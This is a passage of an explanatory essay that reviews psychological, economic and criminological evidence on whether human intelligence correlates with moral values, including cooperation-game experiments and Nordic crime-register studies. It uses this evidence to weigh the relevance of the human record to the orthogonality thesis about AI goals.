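# Human evidence on the relation between intelligence and moral values

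## Intelligence, moral values and why the human link matters for AI

Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether intelligent people are also morally better. They have compared intelligence test scores with honesty in the classroom, criminal convictions, donations to charity, answers to moral dilemmas and conduct in laboratory games. The work began in education, criminology and eugenics. It now also matters to the debate on artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems keep getting more capable, and inferring their values from their abilities requires some view of how the two are connected.

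The usual starting point in that debate is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end, and an agent can use that skill to pursue any end. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would probably not stay intelligent for long.

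People answer the thesis by pointing to humans because humans are the familiar example of minds with both intelligence and values, and many observers think the two rise together in people. They argue that if better reasoning tends to make a person morally better, it might do the same for a machine.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses a careful version of this answer by the philosopher Peter Railton, who takes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as a sign that learning about the world and learning moral values depend on each other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has also argued from the human record. Armstrong uses the same record to support the other side. He opens his defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* with a list of famous scientists whose morals ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) through vindictive (Newton) to evil, as with Shirō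 Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. The list shows that a brilliant person can be wicked, but not how often that happens, since Armstrong chose the names for their variety.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so even a strong correlation between intelligence and good values in humans would not refute it, and Dung accepts that Railton's hypothesis is strictly compatible with it. But the human evidence might change how likely bad goals seem. If intelligence brought good values by default, a superintelligent machine with terrible goals would be possible but unlikely, and most of the practical worry would disappear. Bostrom gives a reason to be cautious about inferring this from humans. He pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny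 Hill are close neighbours. A trend inside the cluster may not continue outside it, and whether it does will depend on what produces the trend in people.

### What intelligence tests measure

In 1994 Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's *The Bell Curve* set off a public row about intelligence testing, and the American Psychological Association appointed a task force to report what researchers knew. "Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns" (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), the resulting report, is still a good guide to the basics. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is also likely to be good at completing visual patterns. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed that part of the variation in scores on every such test can be attributed to a single common factor, which he called g, for general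 intelligence.

IQ scores estimate g. Test makers set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About 95% of people therefore score between 70 and 130. A score shows how a person compares with others of the same age, so a child who scores 100 at six and again at eighteen has learned a lot in between but is still average for their age. People's scores relative to their peers are fairly stable. In one group of children tested every year, scores at six correlated 0.77 with scores at eighteen.

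Researchers disagree about what g is. Neisser and colleagues list theorists who saw it as a kind of mental energy, abstract reasoning ability, the speed of nerve processes, or a mere statistical regularity. The pattern of correlations is consistent with a single underlying cause but does not prove one, because other factors, such as schooling, could also raise several abilities together.

IQ tests also leave out a good deal. Their problems are clearly stated, with all the necessary information and a single right answer, which is seldom true of a quarrel at work or a decision about an ageing parent. One study of betting on harness races found that the most skilled gamblers used a complex mental model with as many as seven interacting variables, and that their skill did not correlate with their IQ. So IQ is a useful measure of something real, and nearly all the human evidence relies on it,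 but it is a proxy for Bostrom's "intelligence", which covers success at planning in general.

### Five meanings of "more moral"

Morality is defined even more loosely than intelligence. When researchers report that intelligent people are more moral, or less moral, they may have measured how much people cooperate, whether they obey the law, how well they reason about right and wrong, which moral values they profess, or how much they care about others. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a critical review of the field, notes a similar division among psychologists, some of whom study moral reasoning, some behaviour and some feeling.

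Cooperation is an imperfect guide to moral values, because a person may cooperate with a business partner either out of goodwill or because the partner will retaliate if cheated. The second motive requires foresight but no kindness. Obeying the law is also only a rough guide. A member of the public asked the website AskPhilosophers whether the low average IQ of prisoners showed that intelligence and moral conduct go together. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2012) thought it credible that very young children and mentally impaired people behave morally less often than others, but he did not think prisons could support the larger claim. His first objection was the selfish and highly damaging behaviour found in politics. Much of that behaviour never leads to a court case. Records of offending also omit offenders who are never caught, and intelligence may well help people avoid being caught.

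Judging right and wrong depends partly on reasoning, so we would expect people with high IQs to do it well, however they then behave. Dung points out that a superintelligence might similarly give the best available answers to moral questions, and write excellent ethics papers, without wanting to act on any of it. It would have moral judgement, which is the ability to work out or state what is right, but lack moral motivation, which is wanting to do what is right strongly enough to act. Psychologists' tests of moral development, which sort people's reasoning into stages, mainly measure judgement.

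Professed values raise another difficulty, since a person who thinks critically about moral rules may endorse them less firmly on a questionnaire and still keep them. In a large Danish sample that Neisser and colleagues cite, children with higher IQs committed fewer juvenile offences, though the correlation was weak. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* reports that in two British samples, the second of 857 adults, people of higher cognitive ability expressed weaker support for "moral foundations", meaning broad concerns such as fairness, loyalty and care. Both results could easily be right, because the Danish study counted offences and the British studies asked people to rate their own principles.

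Caring about others for their own sake is the closest human counterpart to a final goal, so it is the meaning of "moral values" that matters most for the orthogonality thesis. It is also the hardest to measure, because researchers have to infer it from people's behavior and self-reports, which also have other causes.

### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence comes as a correlation coefficient, r, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation. At 0 there is no such relation, and at 1 or -1 either measure predicts the other perfectly. The square of r is the share of variance the two measures have in common. IQ correlates about 0.5 with school grades, so the two share about 25% of their variance. This is among the strongest relations between intelligence tests and anything in ordinary life. Neisser and colleagues put the typical correlation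 between IQ and undesirable outcomes such as crime below 0.2 in size.

Suppose that some measure of morality correlates with IQ at r = 0.2, and that the two scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the relation between them is linear). The scores then share 4% of their variance (0.2²). For two people picked at random, the differences between their IQs and between their moral scores are also jointly normal, with the same correlation. The chance that the same person scores higher on both is therefore 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 0.564 for r = 0.2. The more intelligent person has the higher moral score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were uncorrelated.

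| r | Variance in common | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is the more moral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

That is useless for judging individuals, but it matters more at the extremes of IQ. On the same assumptions, about 27 in 100 people with an IQ of 70 would fall more than one standard deviation below the average moral score, compared with about 8 in 100 people with an IQ of 130.

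A correlation alone is not enough to establish a cause. Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both measures and so creates or exaggerates a link between them. Family background is the obvious candidate, since prosperous parents tend to have children who score higher and have less reason to steal. Researchers can adjust for it statistically, and in the Danish sample the correlation between IQ and number of offences shrank only from -0.19 to -0.17 when they held social class constant. But this kind of adjustment removes only the influence of what researchers have measured, and social class is a crude measure of family background.

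Sibling comparisons rule out more alternative explanations. Brothers who grow up together share parents, home and neighbourhood, so if the brother with the higher IQ still tends to do better, those shared influences can't be the explanation. Neisser and colleagues report that he does tend to reach a higher income and social status. The difference could still come from things the brothers do not share, such as different friends, an illness, or the half of their genes (on average) by which they differ. Even a link that survives the comparison may be indirect. A boy with a low IQ score may fail at school, come to hate it and drift into delinquency as a result. His low score would then have contributed to the offence without directly affecting his values.

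The choice of people to study also affects the correlation. Studying only a narrow band of ability, known as range restriction, usually shrinks it, much as height would seem to matter little in basketball to someone who had only watched professionals. In a study of 147 college students, the estimated speed of nerve signals correlated 0.26 with intelligence, and a statistical correction for the students' narrow range raised the figure to 0.37. Comparing a very bright group with an average one, and leaving out everybody in between, can instead make a modest relation look large.

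Single studies are noisy, so reviewers often combine them in a meta-analysis, which pools their results statistically and gives more weight to larger samples. Pooling reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a flaw that all the studies share, and it can mislead if researchers did not publish their disappointing results.

### Research before 1945

The early investigators had few of these safeguards. In 1906 Frederick Adams Woods, an American physician and eugenicist, published grades from 1 to 10 for the intellect and morals of 832 members of European royal families, drawn mainly from biographical dictionaries. *An "American Galton"* (McCann and Fiorito, 2025) describes how he set out to show that heredity governs both traits. Woods thought the bell curve his grades formed counted in their favour, but inaccurate grades can form one too. He conceded that he could not separate heredity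 from environment in the royals' morals, because the worst of them had also grown up at the worst courts, but he still concluded that heredity accounted for more than half. The statistician Udny Yule called his dismissal of environment "extreme and untenable".

In 1936 Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia University, studied intellect and morality in royalty and reported that more intelligent rulers tended to be more moral. Any such study is subject to the halo effect, which Thorndike himself had named in 1920, in which a good general impression of someone raises the ratings of every separate trait. A biographer who admires a king will praise both his judgement and his character, so anyone who rates kings from such biographies will find a correlation that comes partly from the biographers' admiration.

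Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran a much better study in the late 1920s. They gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren, aged 8 to 16, real chances to lie, cheat or steal, along with tests of moral judgement and intelligence, and they investigated whether knowing what is right was related to doing it. The brighter children were more honest. However, many of the temptations were to cheat on school-like tasks, where a child who already knows the answers has less to gain by cheating. Children who cheated in one situation were also often honest in another, so correlations with a single honesty score are doubtful.

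*The relation between morality and intellect* (Chassell, 1935), published by Teachers College at Columbia, is a book-length survey of evidence from psychology, criminology and sociology. Clara Chassell covered the comparisons of delinquents with non-delinquents in a separate monograph, which was sensible because a difference between two chosen groups is a different kind of evidence from a correlation across a whole population. But she was working some forty years before the modern methods of meta-analysis, and with the measures of character then available.

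In 1941 the popular science writer Albert Wiggam announced that science had established that people grow "higher" in "moral character" as their intelligence evolves. *Intelligence and Moral Development* finds little in his evidence to support such confidence. Wiggam relied on Lewis Terman's studies of children with IQs of 140 and above, and said that they had taken tests of moral character as reliable as intelligence tests. He did not name the tests, and he gave no figures on whether they yielded consistent scores or measured what they were supposed to. He wrote that brilliant children choose the right conduct simply because they see that it promises the best consequences. That would make honesty a means to an end for these children, and no one could tell from Wiggam's data whether a child was honest for that reason or valued honesty for its own sake.

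## Laboratory games of cooperation

Economists use laboratory games to separate goodwill from self-interest, which Wiggam could not do. The experimenter sets the payoffs, and so decides whether cooperation is profitable. The players stay anonymous and take home real money. If clever players cooperate more only when it is profitable, they are probably just using their intelligence to earn more. If they are also more generous when they have nothing to gain, they may care more about other people.

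### When cooperation pays

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives the payoffs used in the experiments in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019). The first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row.

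| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **Defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

Game theorists write T for the temptation payoff (50), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (48), P for the punishment of mutual defection (25) and S for what the lone cooperator gets (12). In a game played once, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. It earns 50 rather than 48 if the partner cooperates, and 25 rather than 12 if the partner defects. Two players who both reason this way get 25 each, although both would have got 48 by cooperating.

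Repetition changes the calculation because a partner can retaliate. Suppose that after every round the game goes on with probability δ, the continuation probability, and otherwise stops. Suppose also that both players follow the strategy known as grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for as long as the game lasts. The chance of reaching the second round is δ, the chance of reaching the third is δ², and so on, so a player who keeps cooperating can expect to earn

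R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 2/25 = 0.08, so players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 8%.

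Cooperation may not arise even when it can sustain itself. Universal defection is also stable, because no player gains by being the only one to cooperate, so players need some confidence in each other to escape it. How much they need can be calculated from the average points per round that grim trigger and always defecting earn. At δ = 0.75, when a game lasts four rounds on average, grim trigger earns 48 against a partner who also uses it, while always defecting earns 31.25. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger earns 21.75 and always defecting earns 25. A player therefore gains 16.75 by trying cooperation with a willing partner and loses 3.25 by trying it with an unwilling one, so trying it earns more on average if the chance of a willing partner is above 16% (3.25/20). At δ = 0.5, when a game lasts two rounds on average, the gain falls to 10.5, the loss rises to 6.5, and the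 required chance rises to 38%. The shorter game therefore requires much more trust, even though both values of δ are far above the 0.08 needed for cooperation to sustain itself.

### Players sorted by ability

Proto and colleagues recruited students at the University of Warwick and gave them Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes that psychologists often use to estimate general intelligence. Two days later the students came back to play games, with the higher scorers in some sessions and the lower scorers in others. The researchers did not explain the sorting, and of about 100 students they asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that it had to do with intelligence. For 45 minutes each student played a series of repeated games, each with a new, randomly chosen partner from the same session.

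At δ = 0.75, the two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group.

This large gap grew out of small differences in how players responded to each other. Lower scorers were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues count this as an error because it gains two points now but loses more later, and none of the strategies the students seemed to be following includes it. They compare it to goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but still doesn't apply it. Such a defection usually brings retaliation, and students who had met uncooperative partners were less willing to start the next game by cooperating.

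When the researchers lowered δ to 0.5, the gap mostly disappeared. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session where it rose sharply. I would not dismiss that session as noise, since the arithmetic above allows cooperation at δ = 0.5 in any group that becomes trusting enough. Still, the other high-scoring sessions show that able students' cooperation depends on the incentives. The lower scorers also played the short game rather well, since always defecting was their most profitable strategy given how others in their sessions behaved, and by the researchers' estimate they chose it 77% of the time. In the longer game, they still chose constant defection 44% of the time, although conditional cooperation would have earned them 28% more.

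In the stag hunt, two players get 48 each if both choose "stag", while a player who chooses "hare" gets a safe 25. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who chooses stag. Both ability groups soon settled on stag and stayed there. The gap between them appeared only in games where a player could gain a little now but lose more later. That fits goal neglect, but it would also fit greed, because a greedy player has no reason to desert in a stag hunt either.

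### Errors, and why able players turn harsh

Outside the laboratory, people mostly deal with others of different ability. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) therefore compared groups sorted by ability with mixed groups. They sorted 108 of their 214 Heidelberg participants by Raven score and put the other 106 into mixed sessions, with the same payoffs and δ = 0.75. The lower scorers had estimated IQs of 76 to 106 and the higher scorers 102 to 127, so "lower ability" is relative here.

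Ability again had no detectable effect on the first move. Over the first 20 games, the cooperation rate was about 10 percentage points higher in high-ability sessions than in mixed sessions, and about 22 points lower in low-ability sessions. Later, the rates in high-ability and mixed sessions became statistically indistinguishable, while the rate in low-ability sessions stayed just as far behind. Mixing therefore helped the lower-ability players a lot. The higher-ability players earned less than they would have among their peers, but average earnings across all players were higher.

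After a partner defected, the more able players in mixed sessions were also less likely to keep cooperating than equally able players in sorted sessions. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model of errors.

The model represents a strategy as a simple machine that is always in one of a few states. Tit-for-tat, for example, has a "cooperate" state and a "defect" state. It starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A player makes an error in transition by moving to the wrong state, perhaps after losing track of the plan or of what has just happened. A player makes an error in action by pressing the wrong button while in the right state. The model ranks strategies from most to least harsh: always defecting; grim trigger, which defects forever once the partner has defected; tit-for-tat, which cooperates again once the partner does; and always cooperating.

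If nobody makes errors, it doesn't matter whether players use grim trigger or tit-for-tat with each other, because nobody defects and punishment never begins. Even rare errors make tit-for-tat do better. One error by a grim-trigger player ends cooperation until the game stops or somebody makes another error, whereas tit-for-tat players can recover more easily. As errors become more common, tit-for-tat's forgiveness helps less, because an error-prone partner will not respond to it reliably. If half of all transitions go wrong, the partner's next state is random. Neither cooperating nor defecting then influences the partner, so always defecting is the only strategy that survives.

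Proto and colleagues then let a simulated population drift towards whichever strategy is currently earning the most. The higher the error rate, the wider the range of starting points from which everybody ends up defecting. Their estimates from the real sessions show the same pattern:

| Sessions | Errors in action | Errors in transition | Play best described as always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
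| High ability | 2.8% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Mixed | 3.8% | 1.8% | 11% |
| Low ability | 7.1% | 2.7% | 29% |

The researchers inferred these error rates by assuming that each player followed one of four strategies for five games at a stretch and counting departures from it as errors. A student who deliberately took two extra points would therefore look just like one who had lost track. The link between individual IQ and errors is also small. An IQ 15 points higher was associated with an error rate about 1.7 percentage points lower in action and 0.8 points lower in transition. Under the model, differences of this size could still grow into large ones, because each error also affects the partner's later choices.

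It also shows why harsh play is poor evidence of harsh values. The able players in the mixed sessions were the same sort of people as those in the high-ability sessions, but by chance they played with different partners.

### When players know each other's scores

None of these players knew how able their partners were. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they were told both partners' ability. The more able player in a pair trusted the partner less and cooperated less.

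Lambrecht and colleagues also studied the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. When the two outcomes were nearly equal in value, more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome, and coordination suffered. When the inequality was large, they tended to give way, and pairs settled more often on the outcome that favoured the less intelligent player. The researchers conjecture that when coordination is difficult, a known difference in ability helps the pair settle who gets the better deal.

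The fall in cooperation is roughly what we would expect from the error model, since a player who anticipates mistakes has less reason to be lenient, so I don't think it shows either kindness or unkindness. But it is evidence against the idea that intelligent people have a strong general disposition to treat others well, because merely learning that a partner had scored lower made them less cooperative.

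### University averages and pairs of players

In an earlier, often cited study, the economist Garett Jones (2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from different universities and found that cooperation rose by 5% to 8% for every 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT, an American entrance test. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite the result in support of their own but call it "very indirect", because students at those universities differed in many other ways. Family wealth could easily be one of them. Even if ability were responsible, a university's average does not show whether its higher scorers were the ones cooperating. A few able players may have led the rest to cooperate, as seems to have happened in the mixed sessions in Heidelberg.

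Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) later tested ability directly in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, which had students at George Mason University play ten rounds with one partner. All the students knew the number of rounds, so in theory they should never have cooperated. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. In practice the students cooperated in 40% of rounds. Pairs with higher average Raven scores cooperated more and were better off for it, although this took them further from the theoretical prediction. Abler individuals were also more likely to keep cooperation going in the second round.

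The older studies that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review found a weaker relation. When twins played 100 rounds against each other, a pair's average IQ correlated 0.31 with how often both cooperated. In a 150-round game between other pairs, the correlation was 0.1, which could have been chance. Several studies that compared individuals found no clear relation between a person's own intelligence score and how much that person cooperated. The large gap at Warwick was therefore probably due in large part to the sorting, which put able players together and gave a small advantage time to build up. It doesn't show how much one bright person would differ from one average person.

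### Games played once

In a game played only once, players don't have to worry about retaliation or their reputation, so if more intelligent players cooperated more, it would be hard to explain as shrewd self-interest. The findings conflict on whether they do.

In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) tested 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. Of those at or below the median on an intelligence test, 53% cooperated, compared with 37% of those above it. They argue that our ancestors rarely met strangers anonymously and only once, so people treat such a game as an ordinary encounter unless they are intelligent enough to recognize how unusual it is.

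The evidence for this is thin. By my calculation, a gap of 53% to 37% between groups of 38 and 30 people would arise by chance about one time in five. The paper's analysis of the full range of scores found a relation that was only narrowly statistically significant, and it found none within the upper half of the sample. Only three of the 68 participants had estimated IQs below 100, so we can't learn much from the study about people in general.

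Johannes Lohse's *Smart or Selfish* (2014) got the opposite result with a better design. It used a public goods game, a social dilemma for more than two people. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and could keep them, at 20 cents each, or put them in a common pot. A token in the pot paid 10 cents to every member, so the giver lost 10 cents and the other three gained 30 between them. Lohse measured ability with the cognitive reflection test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

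Among the 108 people in the basic version, those who got no questions right gave 44% of their tokens, and those who got all three right gave 73%. Lohse suspected that some of the giving was confusion, so he had another 64 people share the pot with a computer program that received no money, which meant that giving helped nobody. Low scorers still gave 36% of their tokens, not significantly different from what low scorers gave to humans, while everybody else gave about 25%. Confusion therefore seems to have made low scorers look more generous than they were, and the link between reflection and cooperation may be stronger than it appears in the raw figures.

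A conflicting result weakens this evidence that reflective people are kinder. Lohse reports that Nielsen and colleagues (2014) used the same reflection test in a public goods game and found the highest scores among strict free riders, the people who gave nothing however much the others gave.

Researchers can remove strategy with a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Chen, Chiu and colleagues (2012), in *Too smart to be selfish?*, found that students with higher maths scores on the SAT gave more, both in a dictator game and in a series of similar choices about smaller sums. But Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), summarising the field in *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection*, note that students with better college grades tended to keep more in the dictator game. They add that this agrees with Ben-Ner and colleagues (2004),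 who found a negative relation between ability and giving, which held among women, according to Lohse. Grades also reflect effort and ambition, so the maths scores may be the better guide to ability, but it is awkward that two measures of academic success gave opposite results in the same students.

Trust games are more informative because they separate trusting others from repaying their trust. One player decides whether to hand over money, which the experimenter multiplies, and the other decides how much to give back. Burks and colleagues (2009) ran a version with trainee truck drivers. According to Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, drivers with higher Raven scores were more likely to send their five dollars and, in the second role, returned more to partners who had trusted them and less to partners who had not. Their trust may have mostly reflected a greater willingness to take risks, since Kanazawa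 and Fontaine report that the relation between scores and trust was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk.

Two further experiments in *To Trust, or Not to Trust* (2015) found that people with higher reflection scores trusted more but were not significantly more trustworthy. In these experiments, the greater trust did not depend on attitudes to risk. Trustworthiness is a much better test of goodwill than trust, because handing over money can be a sensible bet on the other person's decency, while returning it anonymously, with no further rounds, only costs the giver money.

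### Does thinking make people selfish?

Kanazawa and Fontaine's result would make sense if people were generous by instinct but became selfish when they reflected, because intelligent people may reflect more. The psychologist David Rand has defended a theory of this kind. In daily life we mostly deal with people we will meet again, so cooperation usually pays and becomes a habit. Someone who stops to think in an anonymous one-off game will notice that they lose money by cooperating.

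Researchers test the theory by interfering with people's thinking, for instance by making them decide in a few seconds or memorise a number while they play. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand pooled 67 such studies and found 17.3% more cooperation when the conditions favoured intuition, though only in games where cooperating could not earn the player more money. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments and found a much weaker overall effect, and no detectable effect when they excluded six experiments that had told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason.

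I find Kvarven and colleagues more convincing. Telling people to follow their feelings while sharing out money comes close to hinting that the experimenter wants generosity, whereas a time limit does not. Lohse also tried a time limit, giving 112 people seven seconds to decide. They gave slightly less on average than people with no limit, the opposite of what Rand's theory predicts, although the difference was only weakly significant. Reflection scores were also no longer related to giving under the time limit, so whatever made the reflective students generous in the basic game apparently needed time to work.

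So there is little reason to expect intelligence to make people selfish just by making them think. The experiments also don't show that intelligence makes people less selfish, since a few seconds of time pressure is very different from a lower IQ.

### Patience

Intelligence might also promote cooperation through patience. Defecting in a repeated game brings a small gain now but forfeits larger ones later, so people who care little about the future will defect. Shamosh and Gray (2008) pooled 24 studies of intelligence and delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. More intelligent people tended to discount less, with a correlation of about −0.23, which means the two measures share about 5% of their variance.

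Impatience can be added to the earlier derivation by supposing that a player values each round at only β times the round before it, where β is between 0 and 1. Future rounds then count for less both because the game may end and because the player is impatient, so βδ replaces δ and the condition for cooperation becomes βδ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the Warwick payoffs and δ = 0.75, β has to be at least 0.11. Impatience would therefore make defection worthwhile only for a student who cared about the next round less than roughly a tenth as much as the present one. Since the next round was moments away and the students were paid for all the rounds together, ordinary impatience can hardly explain why the lower scorers defected.

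Patience could matter more in other settings. If the temptation payoff were 80 instead of 50, the threshold would rise to 0.58, and anyone who valued the next round at less than 78% of the present one would defect. Business partners who deal with each other once a year face delays long enough for differences in patience to matter. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues measured patience by offering students ten dollars tomorrow or a larger sum in a week, and a pair's average Raven score still robustly predicted cooperation, so patience probably does not fully explain the link between intelligence and cooperation, even in the laboratory.

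Patience does affect what people want, in that patient players give more weight to the future. But that future is their own, so a patient egoist will cooperate reliably for as long as the relationship is worth keeping.

### Better values or better play?

After the Warwick experiment, Proto and colleagues asked players whether they had cooperated because "I feel that is the right thing to do" or because "It makes me feel nice". The two ability groups did not differ significantly on either question. People sometimes misjudge their own motives, and a questionnaire can miss a small difference, but the answers give no sign that the higher-ability students, who cooperated twice as often, were more principled.

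The researchers also sorted other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. Agreeable students were about 10 percentage points more cooperative in the first round, before they knew how the others would behave, but the difference faded as everybody gained experience. With intelligence, there was no difference at the start and a large one at the end. This is what one would expect if agreeableness affects how people want to treat a stranger, while intelligence affects how quickly they learn which strategy earns more and how consistently they follow it.

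I think that is the right reading of the repeated games. Both ability groups wanted to earn money and were about equally willing to begin by cooperating, but the abler group was better at keeping a profitable arrangement going. The one-shot games are compatible with some further difference in generosity, for which Lohse's reflective students are the best evidence. But other researchers have found differences in the opposite direction, and the people who scored higher in *To Trust, or Not to Trust* were no more inclined than others to return a stranger's money.

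## Criminal records and self-reported offending

Most players in these games were students with small sums at stake, whereas crime does far more harm. In the Nordic countries, researchers can link the criminal records of whole generations of men to the intelligence tests they took for military service. Men with lower scores offend more in all of these data. The reasons are less clear, and they matter here because only some possible causes involve a person's values.

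### From the "feebleminded" offender to a modest correlation

In the early twentieth century, many criminologists treated low intelligence as the main cause of crime. Wright reports in the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence and Crime* that fifty studies from 1910 to 1914 classed an average of 51% of delinquents in institutions as "feebleminded", then the term for people with a marked mental deficiency. Proponents of the theory thought such people could not tell right from wrong or resist a criminal impulse.

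The 51% figure is hard to interpret without similar tests of people outside the institutions. In 1931 the criminologist Edwin Sutherland compared adult offenders with army draftees, who were closer to a cross-section of the public, and found almost the same IQs in both groups. He concluded that intelligence was not a "generally important cause of delinquency", and most criminologists agreed with him until the mid-1970s. Travis Hirschi and Michael Hindelang (1977) then reviewed half a dozen well-known studies and found that IQ predicted delinquency at least as well as race and social class, which were prominent in the theories of the day.

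Wright puts the typical correlation between intelligence and offending at about −0.2, with offenders scoring 8 to 10 IQ points below other people. For comparison, having delinquent friends correlates 0.40 with crime, and having a full-time job −0.13. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such numbers. Scott Menard and Barbara Morse found correlations of −0.08 with minor offences and −0.16 with serious ones among 257 students in San Diego, and called the link negligible. Herrnstein and Murray thought the link was strong enough to justify shifting much of the attention given to poverty and unemployment to low ability.

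Part of this disagreement arises because most people at any level of IQ have no criminal record, so a correlation across the whole population will be small even if the risk at one end of the scale is several times the risk at the other. In the Danish sample described earlier, IQ correlated only −0.19 with the number of offences, but men with two or more offences by age twenty averaged 15 IQ points below men with none.

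### Three Nordic registers

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) examined how offending varied across the range of intelligence in Finland. If low intelligence led to crime only among people with serious intellectual difficulties, offending would fall steeply as scores rose from the bottom of the scale, then level off. The study matched the test scores of 21,513 men born in 1987 to nine measures of offending from official records. The men had taken verbal, mathematical and spatial tests during military service. The records covered ages 15 to 21, according to Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*.

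The relation was close to a straight line, so bright men offended less than average men, who in turn offended less than those below them. The tests graded the men from 1 to 9. Schwartz and colleagues, quoted by Thompson (2015) in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, report that men in the three lowest grades were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the three highest. They found gaps of similar size for their other measures of offending, and for each of the three kinds of reasoning. Thompson puts the gap in violent crime between the bottom and top fifths at about tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with the similar gaps Schwartz and colleagues found, and their figure is safer to rely on.

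Men with the very lowest scores offended a little less than those just above them. Thompson suggests this may be because carers supervise some of the lowest scorers. Among the highest scorers, the decline in offending levelled off or slightly reversed. A nine-point scale of this kind gives the same grade to roughly the top 4% of men, those with IQs above about 126, so the curve cannot show how offending varies among them. The sample also omits part of the "total birth cohort". One commenter on Thompson's post pointed out that men who chose civilian service never took the tests, nor did those whom the army exempted or sent home in the first weeks.

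Galloway and Pudney (2011), in *Initiation into crime*, similarly studied Norwegian men born from 1977 to 1981. They counted police charges in cases that the police considered solved, whether or not a court convicted. Between 22% and 25% of the men in each year's cohort had at least one such charge by the age of 23. At the age when the risk of a first charge peaked, it was between 6 and 17 times as high in the lowest ability group as in the highest, depending on the type of offence. The risk fell most steeply with ability for theft and violence, and least steeply for alcohol and drug offences.

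The largest of the three studies, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), covers 700,514 Swedish men born from 1961 to 1975. It tracks their convictions for violent crime until 2009, when the youngest were in their thirties. Among the brothers in this population, men with no such conviction averaged 5.2 on the nine-point scale, and those with a conviction averaged 3.8, about 10 IQ points lower. The average was 3.8 for men convicted of assault, 3.6 for robbery or homicide and 3.4 for threats, so the men convicted of the most serious crimes did not have the lowest average.

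Frisell and colleagues summarised the relation with a probit coefficient of −0.19 for each step on the scale. A probit model treats the risk of conviction as the tail of a bell curve that shifts with ability. Among full brothers, 6.6% had a violent conviction. At that overall rate, the coefficient implies that about 11% of men with an IQ of 85 and 2.5% of men with an IQ of 115 would have one. Men with an IQ of 85 would be more than four times as likely to have a violent conviction, but nearly nine in ten of them would have none.

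### Offenders who escape detection

All of these figures depend on the police finding the offender. Galloway and Pudney write the problem as

D(A) = P(A) × π(A),

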